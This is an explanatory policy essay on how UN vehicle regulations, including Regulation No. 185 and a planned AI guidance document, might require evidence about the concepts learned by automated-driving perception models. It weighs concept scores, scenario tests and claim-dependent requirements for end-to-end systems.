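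Industry returned to the subject while the current rules were being drafted. On 19 December 2025, the suppliers' association CLEPA and the manufacturers' organisation OICA submitted a clarification of the draft's statement on the use of AI (listed on GlobalAutoRegs). The working party adopted the draft global technical regulation in January 2026.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported the global regulation but asked for objective, performance-based requirements. It objected to rules about manufacturers' internal processes and to simulation requirements that cover individual staff members' qualifications. It also complained that the draft set no clear threshold for sufficient validation.

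Manufacturers already present vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, but approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop it, according to the proposal for a UN working group on AI summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The British representative said that existing regulations, including those on brakes and steering, require a safety assessment, but there is no UN framework for assessing AI (GlobalAutoRegs). The group plans to submit a reference document in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

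Japan addressed end-to-end systems in a paper of 2 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed first identifying the issues, then discussing them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally considering amendments.

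Japan's later status update, also on GlobalAutoRegs, reports feedback from governments and industry. Common views were that Regulation No. 185 is generally applicable to end-to-end systems, that explainability and finding root causes are important, and that these systems should not be a special case. Japan now wants to begin the second step, which could lead to amendments or only to revised guidance. Japan is interested in explainability mainly as a way to find and correct the causes of failures. Requiring proof before approval that a model has the right concepts would go considerably further.

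The European Commission's outlook on testing, dated 1 October, lists generating evidence and testing the safety case's suitability among the subjects that need more work. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, under which authorities would examine a company's procedures for data, development, validation and updates. One stated advantage is that AI products would not need special test procedures. The system could lead more companies to check their models' concepts, but an authority that examined only procedures would not know how well a particular model had done in those checks.

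According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's next phase begins on 7 December 2026 in The Hague, with safety cases and end-to-end systems on the agenda. The plan includes at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). If the parties do not block Regulation No. 185, it will have taken about a year to go from the working party to entry into force. At the same pace, amendments from the final round would apply from about early 2030. A disputed requirement about concepts would be difficult to pass because the group decides by consensus and its mandate requires proposals to be performance based and technology neutral.

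### The case for a requirement

The main argument for a requirement is that a vehicle's behaviour can leave it undetermined which concepts its perception system has learned, however many tests the vehicle passes. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's scenario tests evaluate the whole system's behaviour instead of its components' mechanisms. In his view, type approval never resolves the uncertainties, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on the road, which makes the public subjects of an experiment. Not every uncertainty can be removed before sale, but a manufacturer with access to the concept outputs could check fairly cheaply for confusion between pedestrians and red lights.

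The need for evidence about concepts is more urgent when a manufacturer reuses perception software, whether by adding a driving mode, entering a country with different traffic rules or installing the software in another vehicle. A previously harmless confusion could become dangerous, as in the ambulance example, even though the perception software had not changed.

A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, partly addresses this problem by treating a retrained model as a new version that needs new validation and assessment. If the new tests include situations where the new rules matter, they may reveal the fault. But a manufacturer that changes only the rules may see no reason to test perception again, and an authority with only the old braking results would not know which distinctions the earlier tests had left out. Concept scores from the original approval would help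 the authority decide whether to require new perception tests.

### The case against

A general requirement for evidence about concepts would favour models that output those concepts explicitly. A neuro-symbolic model has a "pedestrian" output that an assessor can score, while an end-to-end model may have no such output and still drive well. Supporters of the requirement could cite the EU's legal definition of the driving task, which includes recognising and classifying objects, but that definition does not oblige a manufacturer to build a model that labels each object.

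Manufacturers could add named outputs to an end-to-end model, but these might have little to do with how it drives. In the tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 registered obstacles but often failed to brake in time, so a high concept score would have been misleading evidence of safety.

Explanation methods are unreliable, which is a good reason not to make approval depend on heat maps or written reasons. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) proposes a rubric, derived from safety standards, for deciding which explanations are admissible as safety evidence. Unreliability is a weaker objection to concept scores, because an assessor can compare a model's "pedestrian" output with the scene without explaining how the model produced it.

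Industry's preference for objective requirements does not clearly count against concept scores. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticises the standard of a competent and careful human driver as too vague, and an error rate on a fixed set of images is easier to measure. But that error rate measures only one part of the system, and the Alliance wants requirements that define safety outcomes and leave the means to manufacturers.

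The public also cares most about outcomes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers without examining any concepts. A regulator that refused to approve such a car because of a harmless confusion might cause more injuries than it prevented. This argument is strong for a fleet with a long record and stable rules, but much weaker for a new system.

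### Middle courses

An authority could ask for scenarios in which different concepts call for different behaviour, such as a pedestrian crossing beyond the stop line when there is no red light. This works for any design, including end-to-end models, without access to the software. Under SAE International's proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could request such scenarios, following protocols agreed with the manufacturer.

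Recording where the car stops rules out most of the shortcuts in the two-concept example, but the evidence that this would work on real vehicles is mostly theoretical. Even the ambulance test on computer-generated scenes did not isolate wrong concepts as the cause of the models' lower scores. Separating scenarios also cannot test a distinction that makes no difference under the current rules, though a later rule might need it.

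Concept scores on a held-out set would address that gap. The authority would keep a set of fully annotated images that the manufacturer had not seen, and run the model on them. The set need not be enormous, because pairwise coverage of 21 concepts can take as few as eight types of scene. With 300 images of each type, it would have 2,400 images. The concept scores would show if the model had swapped the concepts of pedestrians and red lights, which driving tests in the same scenes would not.

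Choosing a pass mark is harder. An authority would need more complete labels than BDD-OIA provides, and on the computer-generated scenes, better concept scores did not correspond to better results in the ambulance test. These experiments do not support any particular safety threshold.

A manufacturer could also pass by attaching a separate pedestrian detector that has no influence on the driving. To guard against this, the assessor could choose a suitable scene, change the "pedestrian" output while keeping the image the same, and check whether the planned path changes. This test requires more access than scoring the images. Also, a system with several independent ways to detect obstacles might rightly keep braking when one output changes.

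A more flexible approach would require evidence about concepts only when the safety case relies on them. A manufacturer would have to provide concept scores if it claimed that "the system recognises pedestrians", used a proof about the "pedestrian" output or planned to reuse the extractor under new rules. A manufacturer that claimed only that "the vehicle stops for pedestrians under these rules" could rely on behavioural tests, but would need new evidence whenever the rules changed. End-to-end models could still be approved, and the evidence required would depend on the claim rather than the technology.

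This approach seems the easiest to reconcile with the existing rules, which already require a safety case to connect claims with evidence. Its weakness is that assessors would have to notice when an argument implicitly depends on concepts, and authorities have said that they lack a frame of reference for auditing AI. The UN guidance document could explain the distinction without an amendment to either regulation. The forum is due to consider adopting the document in March 2027, and the drafting group will be responsible for updating it.
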